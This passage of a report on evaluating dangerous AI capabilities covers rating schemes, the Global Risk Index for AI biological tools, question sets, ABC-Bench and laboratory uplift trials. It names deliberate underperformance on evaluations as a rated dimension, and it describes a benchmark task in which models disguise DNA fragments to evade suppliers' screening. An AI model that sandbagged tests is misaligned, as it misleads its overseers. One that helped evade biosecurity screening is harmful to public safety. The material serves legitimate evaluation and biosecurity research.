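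RAIL caps a score only if the text contains evidence of a gap, so missing information doesn't lower it. This stops a language model from penalising a project for hallucinated gaps. But it also lets an author keep a 5 by leaving out an admission of unbalanced data that would have reduced the score to 4. That would be a poor incentive for AI companies, which often write the reports on their own evaluations. Rae and colleagues instead place an assessment with missing documentation at the lowest level.

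*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) offers a third way to handle missing information. It rates released versions of AI agents on 40 capabilities, such as whether a run always stops at some limit. Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3 for how well the agent has it, and a separate evidence level for how the raters know. The evidence levels run from documentation, through code and the developer's own runs, to testing by an independent third party. A strong safeguard that raters know only from the manual gets a 3 with weak evidence. If raters could not check an essential capability, they report a range of overall levels and use the lower end as the headline level.

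Naik and colleagues cite the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, as a precedent for this separation. Its seven assurance levels reflect how rigorously a product was evaluated, regardless of which security functions its maker claims. A scale for dangerous-capability evaluations could likewise rate the quality of a test's elicitation separately from the strength of the evidence for that quality.

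AgentStripes then brings the two back together in an overall score. The credit for a capability is

credit = (rating ÷ 3) × evidence factor

where the factor is 0.50 for documentation, 0.70 for most code and 1.00 for independent testing. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation earns 0.50, and an adequate one that raters found in the code earns 0.47. These are very different situations with nearly the same credit, and Naik and colleagues accordingly publish the separate profiles beside the score.

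A weighted average of the credits determines how many "stripes" an agent earns, up to seven, and gates then limit the result. An agent with a safety-gate capability rated below 2 cannot get more than one stripe, and no agent can get more than two without evidence from actual runs. In a trial on 30 public agents, using only code and documentation, 17 got one stripe, one got two, and the level of the other 12 was undetermined. The gates affected the final levels far more than the average did. Naik and colleagues varied the weights, evidence factors and some other settings at random 2,000 times, and the level changed for at most one agent, but loosening the safety gate by one point changed it for 13. They set these thresholds by their own judgement and have not yet calibrated them.

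The trial also gives a reason to publish the profile. A second panel of language-model judges, given the same files as the first, assigned the same level to 27 of the 30 agents. In a comparison of 22 agents where the files mostly differed too, the panels agreed on only 11 levels, which is no better than chance. Their ratings of individual capabilities still agreed well when both panels had given one. The levels differed mainly because one panel could not rate an essential capability that the other could, and a gate turned that gap into a different level.

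### One evaluation under three rules

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model tries to break into a simulated company network. Raters score the evaluation on six dimensions, using levels from 0 to 3 like those used to rate simulations.

| Dimension | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 3 | Outside experts reviewed every step of the attack |
| Realism of the tasks | 2 | Outsiders compared some of the tasks with real break-ins |
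| Reliability | 3 | An independent team repeated the runs and got similar scores |
| Human baseline | 3 | Professionals attempted every task, and outsiders checked their times |
| Elicitation | 1 | The testers tried a few prompts and discussed them with colleagues |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0 | Nobody checked for it |

Suppose a company's policy accepts results only from tests at level 2 or above. A test's separate ratings average exactly 2, and the lowest is 0.

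| Rule | If the model breaks in | If the model fails to break in |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Accept the result | Accept the result |
| Lowest dimension | Reject the result | Reject the result |
| Full profile | Accept: poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance could only have hidden ability | Reject: either could explain the failure |

Only the profile, combined with targets like Sandia's, distinguishes ruling a capability in from ruling it out. To rule the capability in, the company might require a 2 for the threat model, realism and reliability, and no minimum score for elicitation or underperformance. To rule it out, the company might require a 2 on all six dimensions. The company should set these targets before the test, because someone who already knows the result can choose whichever dimensions support the verdict they want.

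Because the levels are ordinal, the average also depends on arbitrary labels. A second evaluation with a 2 on every dimension would have the same average as this one. If the raters had labelled the same four levels 0, 1, 2 and 10, the first evaluation would average 5.5 and the second 2. With the labels 0, 5, 9 and 10, the first would average 7.3 and the second 9.

Missing information also changes the result. Suppose the report did not mention underperformance, so outsiders did not know whether the testers had checked for it. Under RAIL's rule, the raters would ignore that dimension, and the lowest rating would rise to 1. Under the AgentStripes approach, they would report a range from 0 to 1, with 0 as the headline rating. Reporting the range is more honest because it shows that one more document from the testers might determine the rating.

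### Which rule to use

An average is acceptable for a rough view of many tests, such as whether a funder's fifty projects are improving. But it hides the single flaw that makes a result worthless, so nobody should use it to accept or reject a particular test. Oberkampf and colleagues advise against combining ratings, but concede that senior reviewers often insist on it. In that case, they recommend always reporting the minimum, average and maximum together. The invented evaluation would then appear as 0, 2 and 3, and readers could see from the 0 that it has a serious weakness, but not where.

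Using the lowest rating as the overall score suits a decision in which one weak part can make the whole result misleading, such as releasing a model because an attack failed. Raters should apply this rule only to the dimensions on which the decision depends, or they will reject sound demonstrations of danger. The rule also hides progress. If the testers made their tasks more realistic, the evaluation would still score 0. Adding a first check for underperformance might raise the score to 1, but it would stay there until they improved both that check and their elicitation. The rule also assumes that a 1 for elicitation is as bad as a 1 for the human baseline, which needs to be justified.

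A full profile is best for planning improvements and for readers who may use the ratings to make decisions the raters cannot foresee. It takes more work to produce, gives people more ratings to dispute, and requires readers who know why elicitation matters more when a model fails a task than when it succeeds. A regulator without such readers could still ask for the profile and judge whether an evaluation passes by its lowest rating on the dimensions the regulator named in advance.

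## Assessing a capability before a test exists

The test of a simulated network break-in included tasks, repeated runs and professionals to compare the model with. For many dangerous capabilities, nobody has built such a test, and an assessor has only a threat model, some published papers and the opinions of experts. By working carefully with these, the assessor can bring a property to level 2 on Kwa's scale, where someone has stated what would count as observing it.

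AI-enabled biological tools are the main case. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools* (Smith, Rose and colleagues) describes them as narrow but highly capable AI tools trained on biological data. One of these tools might predict a protein's shape from its sequence or propose a new protein, whereas a chatbot answers questions in ordinary language. Scientists use the tools to search for drugs and vaccines, but some could also help someone develop a biological weapon. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Halstead) says that the tools may pose greater risks than chatbots.

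### From a threat model to ratings

The assessor starts with a threat model, then breaks the harm into steps and lists the capabilities each step needs. Biosecurity researchers call this sequence a risk chain. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies one to ESM3, a family of AI models for proteins, and matches the models' capabilities to the steps they could help with. Assessors who skip this stage may rate how impressive a tool is, even though it may help only with a step that was never difficult. The list is also useful if someone later writes a test. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, want benchmarks based on this kind of task breakdown.

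Next the assessor gathers the literature: the developers' own papers, other groups' attempts to use the tool, and any laboratory results. The ratings can't be much better than this material. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on both chatbots and biological tools and found the studies nascent, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. The assessor should therefore note who made each claim and whether they confirmed it in a laboratory or only on a computer.

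Experts then rate each capability without seeing one another's answers. They use anchored descriptions, which define each rating in words, because one expert's "moderate" may be another's "severe". Here is an invented example of anchors for a single step in a risk chain.

| Rating | How much the tool helps with the step |
|---|---|
| 0 | It does nothing that the step requires |
| 1 | It saves an expert time on work the expert could do anyway |
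| 2 | It replaces a long series of experiments |
| 3 | It lets an expert do something nobody could do before |

These anchors assume an expert user because, as the research organisation RAND points out, biological tools generally take specialised expertise to operate. An assessor worried about novices would need different anchors. Assessors should also rate the strength of the evidence separately, as in AgentStripes, because otherwise a paper that exaggerates its results could lead them to give a weak tool a 3.

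Finally, the assessor records dissent. If four experts give a tool a 1 and the fifth gives it a 3, the average of 1.4 matches nobody's opinion, and the fifth expert may be the only one who has used the tool. A useful record gives each dissenter's reasons and the evidence that would change their mind. Researchers in this field disagree strongly. Some consider today's biological tools unlikely to add to real-world risk, while others think AI tools are highly likely to make attackers much more capable.

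The choice of experts can also affect the rating, since virologists might overlook how hard software is to run and programmers might overlook how often laboratory work fails. Del Castello and Willis (2025), in *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent Development Capabilities*, asked experts to rate the current and near-term maturity of eight biotechnologies, and recommended that later work consult a broader variety of experts.

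In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. RAND published one in 2025 on the theoretical limits of AI-enabled pathogen design. Organisers should keep the first-round answers, since experts may move towards the group's view without having learned anything new.

### The case for reading before testing

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants governments to begin with this kind of assessment. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues argue that direct tests will be hard to set up in the near term because the tools differ so much in their inputs, their outputs and the skills they require. For example, a test of whether a protein design tool could produce new toxins would be useless for a tool that assembles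 genomes.

A government could decide to test only the riskiest tools, but Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet identify them. A few companies make the leading chatbots, while many universities and firms make the leading biological tools. The computing power used to train a tool is also a poor guide to its risk. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, with about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than 3,000 times as many. The main bottleneck in developing a weapon is also unclear and may depend on the attacker. A group with few resources might gain most from tools that make known work cheaper, and a well-funded group from tools that help design something new.

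Writing a test can also be hazardous, because testers may have to describe a task that a weapon maker would need to complete, and the description could help someone make a weapon. Smith and colleagues would therefore consider tests only where the literature and experts don't settle a decision. Specialists would first probe the tool by hand (red-teaming). If they found it could provide harmful information, engineers could build an automated test to check later models for the same ability.

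The argument from hazard is strong, but the argument from ignorance counts against both methods. If nobody understands the threat well enough to choose which tools to test, the experts don't understand it well enough to rate the tools either. Smith and colleagues expect that doing the assessments will improve that understanding, which is plausible because a panel can revise a rating far more easily than a laboratory can rebuild a test. But more reading will not expose a false claim in a paper if nobody has tried to reproduce the result.

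Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have called for a standard evaluation suite. It would test every developer's tools on the same tasks, and a government could compare results from year to year without relying on what developers chose to publish. Some testing was already under way when *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) was published. Since July 2024, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had been assessing how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard experimental tasks, such as maintaining and separating cells. But GPT-4o is a general chatbot, so this work does not resolve the objection that biological tools are too varied for one suite.

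The disagreement is partly about timing. Before writing a test suite, developers must decide which capabilities to include, which requires the reading and expert judgement that Smith and colleagues recommend. Smith and colleagues also accept that some high-risk categories may need tests. A shared suite looks feasible for a category with many similar tools, such as protein design, but much less feasible for the whole field.

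AI agents could weaken the case against testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes agents that plan, use outside software and carry out complex workflows on their own. If an agent can operate many biological tools, testers could give it a task and let it choose among them, so they would not need a specialist for each tool. Agents also make the literature less informative, because a paper about one tool does not show what an agent could do with several.

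### The Global Risk Index

The Centre put its approach into practice with RAND Europe, RAND's European arm, in the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, presents the method in six steps: define categories, search for tools, shortlist them, assess the landscape, assess each tool and compute a composite score. The eight categories cover:

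- viral vector design
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- pathogen property prediction
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- host–pathogen interaction prediction
- experimental design, simulation and automation

The search found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, and the team assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives a total of 1,107 for what appears to be the same analysis. Smith and colleagues had expected assessments to require so few resources that nobody would have to select a small subset of tools, but the Index's ratings cover only 5% of the tools found.

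The team looked at when and where the tools came out, which steps in the risk chain they could help with, and their potential for change. It rated each finalist on misuse-relevant capabilities and on maturity and availability. "Maturity" here describes the tool, not the method of judging it. The composite score placed each tool in one of three groups.

| Group | Tools | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
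| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, after a case-by-case assessment |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action required |

These shares describe only the leading tools, not all 1,131. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the high misuse potential of the top 23% to dangerous capabilities and accessibility together. Combining the two helps a government decide which tools need attention first. But depending on the formula, a very capable tool restricted to selected researchers might get the same colour as a less capable one that anyone can download.

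Later reports repeat the finding that 61.5% of the most concerning tools (eight of the 13) are fully open source. The composite score also makes this finding harder to interpret, because if availability raises a tool's score, open tools were more likely to be rated Red in the first place. The analysis found no correlation between misuse-relevant capability and accessibility. This result is more informative because it suggests that developers do not keep the more dangerous tools under tighter control, but it is still weak evidence. With 57 tools, a correlation below about 0.26 would not be statistically significant, and a sample of only advanced tools leaves less variation in capability to correlate with anything. A separate survey cited in the same international report supports the same interpretation, finding that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

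Zakaria presents the Index as a way to choose which tools to assess more deeply, for instance with interactive or computational methods. The Index alone cannot establish whether a tool performs as its developers report, whether outsiders could get it working, or whether its designs would succeed in a laboratory. Zakaria also warns that fixed categories miss risks at their boundaries, and that connecting these tools to general-purpose AI could make misuse easier.

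The Index does not name its 57 finalists. In their April 2026 hackathon project, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate precaution against misuse. They compiled their own list of protein engineering models from Epoch AI's data, but ran into the problem with categories. The list left out ESM3 because the dataset classed it as general-purpose. Withholding the names is sensible, but it stops outsiders from rating the same tools to see whether they get the same colours.

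The ratings will also go out of date quickly, since most of the finalists had appeared within the 18 months before the research. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes existing assessments as mostly static and descriptive, and sets out plans for a platform that RAND will update continuously. A language model would screen new tools based on their technical descriptions before experts review them. Developers would also get a calculator to assess their own tools, though RAND says the calculator will not function as a safety certificate. The screening and the calculator should make ratings more current, but they still depend on developers to describe their tools accurately.

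RAND also published a narrower method in 2026, *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*, which is listed on RAND's publications page for *Adeline E. Williams*. According to its subtitle, the method assesses the risks of using AI to modify "select viral capabilities". It therefore starts from a biological change that someone might attempt, whereas the Index starts from a piece of software. A score for such a change may remain valid when a developer releases a new version of a tool. But someone must still judge which tools could produce the change, and the method covers only the selected capabilities.

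### Measuring agreement between raters

To find out whether a rating depends on who gives it, an assessor can have two people rate the same tools independently and count how often they agree. Some of that agreement will be luck. Cohen's kappa (κ), a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters sort 50 tools into "high concern" and "lower concern", with these results.

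| | Rater B: high | Rater B: lower |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: high | 20 | 5 |
| Rater A: lower | 5 | 20 |

The two raters agree on 40 of the 50 tools, so observed agreement is 0.8. Each rater calls half the tools high concern. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have chosen "high" for a quarter of the tools (0.5 × 0.5) and "lower" for another quarter, which makes chance agreement 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, meaning the raters achieved 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With only 50 tools, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

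The correction matters most when dangerous tools are rare. Suppose each rater flags only five of the 50 tools, and they never flag the same one. They still agree on 40 tools (80%), all rated "lower", but chance agreement is now 0.82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is about −0.11. A reader given only the 80% figure could not tell that the raters never agreed on which tools were dangerous.

With three colours, raters agree by chance less often. If two people each used Red, Amber and neither in the same proportions as the Index, chance agreement would be 0.38, and they would have to agree on about 43 of the 57 tools to reach a kappa of 0.6. Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between Red and Amber as heavily as one between Red and no concern. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, but the assessor should choose the weights before seeing the ratings.

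An assessor can use kappa to check whether a definition is clear enough for Kwa's level 2. A low value often means that the anchors are vague. The assessor can then rewrite them and test them on new tools, because the raters will remember their arguments about the old ones. In a Delphi study, kappa is best calculated from the first-round answers, because answers in later rounds are no longer independent.

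However, raters can agree and still be wrong. Two raters who read the same exaggerated paper may both give a tool a 3, and their kappa could be 1 even if every rating was wrong. Training raters to apply the anchors consistently will raise kappa even if the anchors describe the wrong thing. The virologists who overestimated novices' success in Active Site's trial would have been no more accurate if they had all given the same figure.

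An assessor can check the raters' accuracy by including a few tools whose performance somebody has already measured and hiding those results from the raters. If the raters judge these tools correctly from the remaining literature, their other ratings deserve more trust. The check is imperfect because people have usually written more about the tools they have measured, which makes those tools easier to rate.

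### When to build a test

A test can begin to replace the panel when there is an observable task, a known right answer and someone to compare the tool with. Testers must be able to set the task and watch the tool attempt it, so the task has to be specific, such as "predicts this property of these harmless proteins" rather than "helps with pathogen design". It must also be safe to run and describe, and close enough to the step in the threat model for the result to be evidence about that step.

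The right answer has to come from outside the tool and the panel. For a prediction tool, it could be a laboratory measurement that the developers did not use in training. Design tools are harder to score because nobody has yet measured what a new design does. Someone has to make the design to measure it, and nobody should make the most worrying ones. Testers can use harmless designs as stand-ins or continue to rely on expert judgement.

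To judge how much danger a tool adds, testers need to compare its score with what people can achieve without it. A tool that gets 80% of its predictions right adds little danger if specialists with ten-year-old software get 78%. Since most biological tools still need a skilled operator, the natural comparison is between specialists who have the new tool and specialists who have only older ones. If the threat model concerns a novice with an AI agent, the comparison group must be novices without the agent, and the evaluation becomes a trial with human participants.

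## Moving from a first benchmark to a controlled trial

Testers have five main ways to measure a dangerous capability. They can ask a model questions, give it a task to do with software tools, have people attempt the same task, simulate several steps of a threat model together, or run an uplift study comparing people with and without AI help. These methods mostly become more realistic and more expensive in that order, and biology has examples of all five.

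| Step | Data it needs | Sign that it is not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | A few hundred questions with answers that experts have checked | The best models score near the maximum, or the answers are online |
| Agentic task | Tasks that a program can score, and repeated runs of each model | Models refuse, or fail for reasons unrelated to biology |
| Human baseline | Attempts by a stated group of people under recorded conditions | Most of the people fail because of the test's format |
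| Simulated scenario | Tasks joined in the order the threat model gives | Staff supply a step that an attacker would have to manage alone |
| Uplift study | Enough people in each group to detect the effect that matters | Almost nobody, or almost everybody, succeeds without AI |

Testers need not follow this order strictly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how a company can start with cheap comparisons and stop if the new model is clearly weaker than one it already considers safe. A company might also run an uplift study early to test whether a step that experts call a bottleneck really stops people.

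### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the troubleshooting test on which OpenAI's o3 did so well. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, wrote its 322 questions so that people could not find the answers online. About three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on portions of the test, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61%. With 322 questions, the margin of error on such a score is about five percentage points, so chance explains little of the gap.

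METR (2026) estimates that the VCT cost about $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a broader set of questions about biology research, cost $2.9 million. Once the questions exist, a company can quickly run them on each new model. But models beat most of these tests within months, so each year of useful testing costs more than it first appears.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, examined what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests. Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of the three sets that companies used most, only the VCT still left room for models to score higher in June 2025, and Ho and Berg thought it the most informative. One part of LAB-Bench tests whether models can spot errors that its makers inserted into published laboratory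 protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

They concluded that a low score on these sets is a good sign, but a high score is highly ambiguous. A question set can therefore help rule out a capability, provided the testers got the model's best performance. A high score cannot show that the model can help an amateur make a weapon, because laboratory work takes more than answering questions about it.

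Ho and Berg also complained that companies revealed too little about their other tests. In one of Anthropic's trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and the threshold for concern was five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%. That is possible if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic did not give the range. Publishing it would hardly help an attacker, though companies have good reason to keep some other details secret. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight companies had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

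Their third objection was that the tests missed the physical obstacles that sceptics consider most important. Making a weapon takes hands-on skill, which biologists call tacit knowledge, and a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg suspected that sceptics somewhat overstate the need for tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is poor protection. More written questions will not settle this dispute, because both sides accept that models can answer them.

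Ho and Berg concluded overall that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but could not rule it out. They thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions on that basis. Their critique has held up well, though testers have since produced stronger evidence of the two kinds it found lacking, from tests in which the model does the work and from trials in a real laboratory.

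### Agentic tasks and expert baselines

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks that combine biology with programming. In Fragment Design, a model designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join into a longer sequence. In Screening Evasion, it must also disguise the pieces so that DNA suppliers' safety checks would not recognise them. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes code that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. A program scores the answers against fixed criteria and gives partial credit. Each model attempted each task ten times.

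| Task | Experts' mean score | Models' mean scores | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | Three models refused more than half the time |
| Screening Evasion | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | Three models always refused, and a fourth refused over 90% of the time |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | Only one model ever refused |

The models did worst on Screening Evasion, for which nobody has published a method. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models apply established techniques well but are weaker at solving new problems.

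The experts had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and at least two years of Python programming. Nine to 13 experts completed each task. They had up to five hours per task and were each paid $200 for it. The fees totaled roughly $7,000, so a small human baseline can cost very little compared with the test.

But this baseline is weak. Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on every task, though on Screening Evasion this can only be true of the four models that usually answered. On Fragment Design, the published averages and percentile ranks imply that seven of the 12 experts scored almost zero, four scored about 0.75, and one got full marks. The median expert therefore scored about zero, so any model that earned some credit would have beaten that score. A model with a mean of 0.71 outscored seven experts and lost to five.

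Liu and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the test required a Python script, whereas an expert would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated program or by hand. Several experts made coding errors. They recommend letting experts use their usual tools. Until someone runs that test, the results show that models are good at this kind of biological programming, but not that they design DNA better than a specialist at work.

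Refusals also complicate scoring. Liu and colleagues left refused attempts out of the averages, while *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) counted them as zero on a set of virology design tasks. Scoring a refusal as zero makes a model that could do the task look incapable, and leaving refusals out gives no score for a model that always refuses. To rule out a capability, testers need a version of the model that does not refuse.

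As *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out, they also need good software around the model, which lets it plan and use other programs and can make it more capable than it would be alone.

Success is easier to interpret than failure. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write code for a real robot, using the instructions from a commercial DNA assembly kit. A human assistant photographed the robot's layout for the model and sent back any error messages until the code ran. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. This shows that the model can do a narrow task when a person is present and the supplies are already on the bench. The model did better on the real robot than in simulation, probably because in simulation it did not always check its own code. A test that runs only on a computer can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

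### When every attempt fails

Suppose a model tries an agentic task ten times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest success rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no successes is

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For ten attempts this is about 0.26, so a model that succeeds a quarter of the time could still fail ten times in a row.

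| Attempts with no success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Even a 1% success rate may be too high if it is easy to try again after failing. Someone who could let an agent try 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. In a laboratory, where each attempt may take days and use up materials, the same rate is less worrying.

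The formula also works in reverse. Two models got perfect scores in all ten runs of the robot task, reported as 1.00 ± 0.00, but they could still fall short of a perfect score up to 26% of the time. The three successful runs on the real robot are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

All these figures depend on the attempts being independent and typical. Ten runs with the same prompt can all fail because of one badly worded sentence in it. The formula then gives an upper bound on the model's success rate with that prompt, but not with a better one.

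### Simulated scenarios

ABC-Bench's three tasks correspond to steps on one possible path to a hazardous DNA sequence, but each is scored separately. A model that succeeded at each step 80% of the time would complete all three only 51% of the time if its failures were independent. They may not be, because an agent could notice and correct an early mistake or carry it through every later step. To measure how often a model completes all three, testers have to run the steps in sequence, starting each from the result of the previous one.

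The Frontier Model Forum's report calls this a threat simulation. It helps in ruling out a capability because evaluators don't have to assume which step is the bottleneck. If well-equipped testers cannot get through the simulation with the model's help, that is evidence that its help isn't enough to complete the whole path, whatever stopped them. A success shows that the model can help with the steps in the simulation, but doesn't show that it can help with those the organisers left out.

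Paper simulations mainly require expert time, because specialists must write a realistic scenario and mark long answers. Anthropic's planning trial was a simulation of this kind. Ho and Berg doubted how much such a trial reveals about physical obstacles, because someone with a good plan for obtaining equipment still has to obtain it.

Safety limits how realistic a laboratory simulation can be. Active Site deliberately kept the tasks in its trial biologically unconnected, so participants practised several of the steps for producing a virus but never combined them into one project. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that participants who succeeded in the trial could run such a project or set up a laboratory.

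### Uplift studies on a computer and in the laboratory

An uplift study is the only one of the five that directly measures how much difference AI makes to people. It doesn't have to involve a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues had novices work on eight sets of biology tasks, including the VCT and ABC-Bench, with either several AI models or only the internet. Ten people without scientific training answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did the longer tasks, each under one condition.

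Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts, who had the internet but no AI, on three of the four sets with expert scores. But models alone often did better than the novices using them. An uplift study measures the person and the model together, so it can miss much of what the model could do for someone more skilled at using it. The finding about written questions also comes from only ten people, however many questions they answered.

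*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot that moved the comparison into the laboratory. Ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

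The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could give instructions by voice and video, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that uplift studies should record such details and give up on statistical significance, because people vary too much and the studies will usually be small. That is good advice for a pilot, but a company that wants to know whether its model doubles novices' chances of success has to estimate the size of the effect, and ten participants are too few for that.

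Active Site's trial was designed to provide it. The 153 novices could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. All the novices had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment, and the people judging the results did not know who was in which group. Hong and colleagues registered their main comparison in advance, so they could not choose a more favourable one afterwards.

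The AI group did no better than the internet group at completing all three core tasks (5.2% against 6.6%), but some of the other results favoured AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells. This last difference was statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues did not adjust for having made several comparisons.

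AI helped less with molecular cloning, in which participants assembled DNA. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but got them right no more often, because models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model.

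Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit and Hong and colleagues did not, but the two results are compatible. A novice can fill in a form by copying a correct answer from a model, but laboratory work also requires recognising a wrong answer before it ruins a week's work.

### How many people a trial needs

The difference between the two groups in Active Site's trial was −1.4 percentage points, calculated from four successes among 77 people and five among 76. Its standard error is

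√(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −9 to +6 points. A method better suited to such small counts gives about −10 to +7. The internet group's rate was 6.6%, so the trial is compatible with AI roughly doubling the success rate or making success much rarer.

The group sizes were reasonable given what the planners expected. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference (the trial's power). But the tasks were much harder than expected, so even if AI had tripled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 73% chance of detecting the effect.

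A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for 80% power, with a two-sided test at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The formula is approximate, especially when successes are rare.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | about 70 |
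| 5% | 25% | about 50 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 320 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with that test would still take about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as they had. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took a team of four more than a year. At the same average cost per participant, a trial with 640 people would cost about $8 million, though the real figure should be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

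Whether the trial was too small depends on the effect someone needs to rule out. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Active Site had more than enough participants to detect a fivefold increase like that, and its confidence interval excludes an increase that large. For mid-2025 models and novices like these, the trial therefore settles the question for somebody who would act only on a fivefold increase, but not for somebody who would act on a doubling.

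Testers can also change the task. Romero-Severson and colleagues want one so hard that almost nobody can finish it without AI, which leaves room for AI to help. Growing cells was too easy by this standard. In the internet group, 55.3% succeeded, so AI could have raised the success rate by a factor of at most about 1.8. Very hard tasks suit a search for large effects, but a small trial that uses them will miss smaller ones, as the last row of the table shows.

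A larger pilot would help find the right difficulty. After its study, Active Site had to lower its target for virus production fivefold because participants had received too little of one material to reach the original target. It made this change before anyone knew which results belonged to which group.

### Getting more from the same participants

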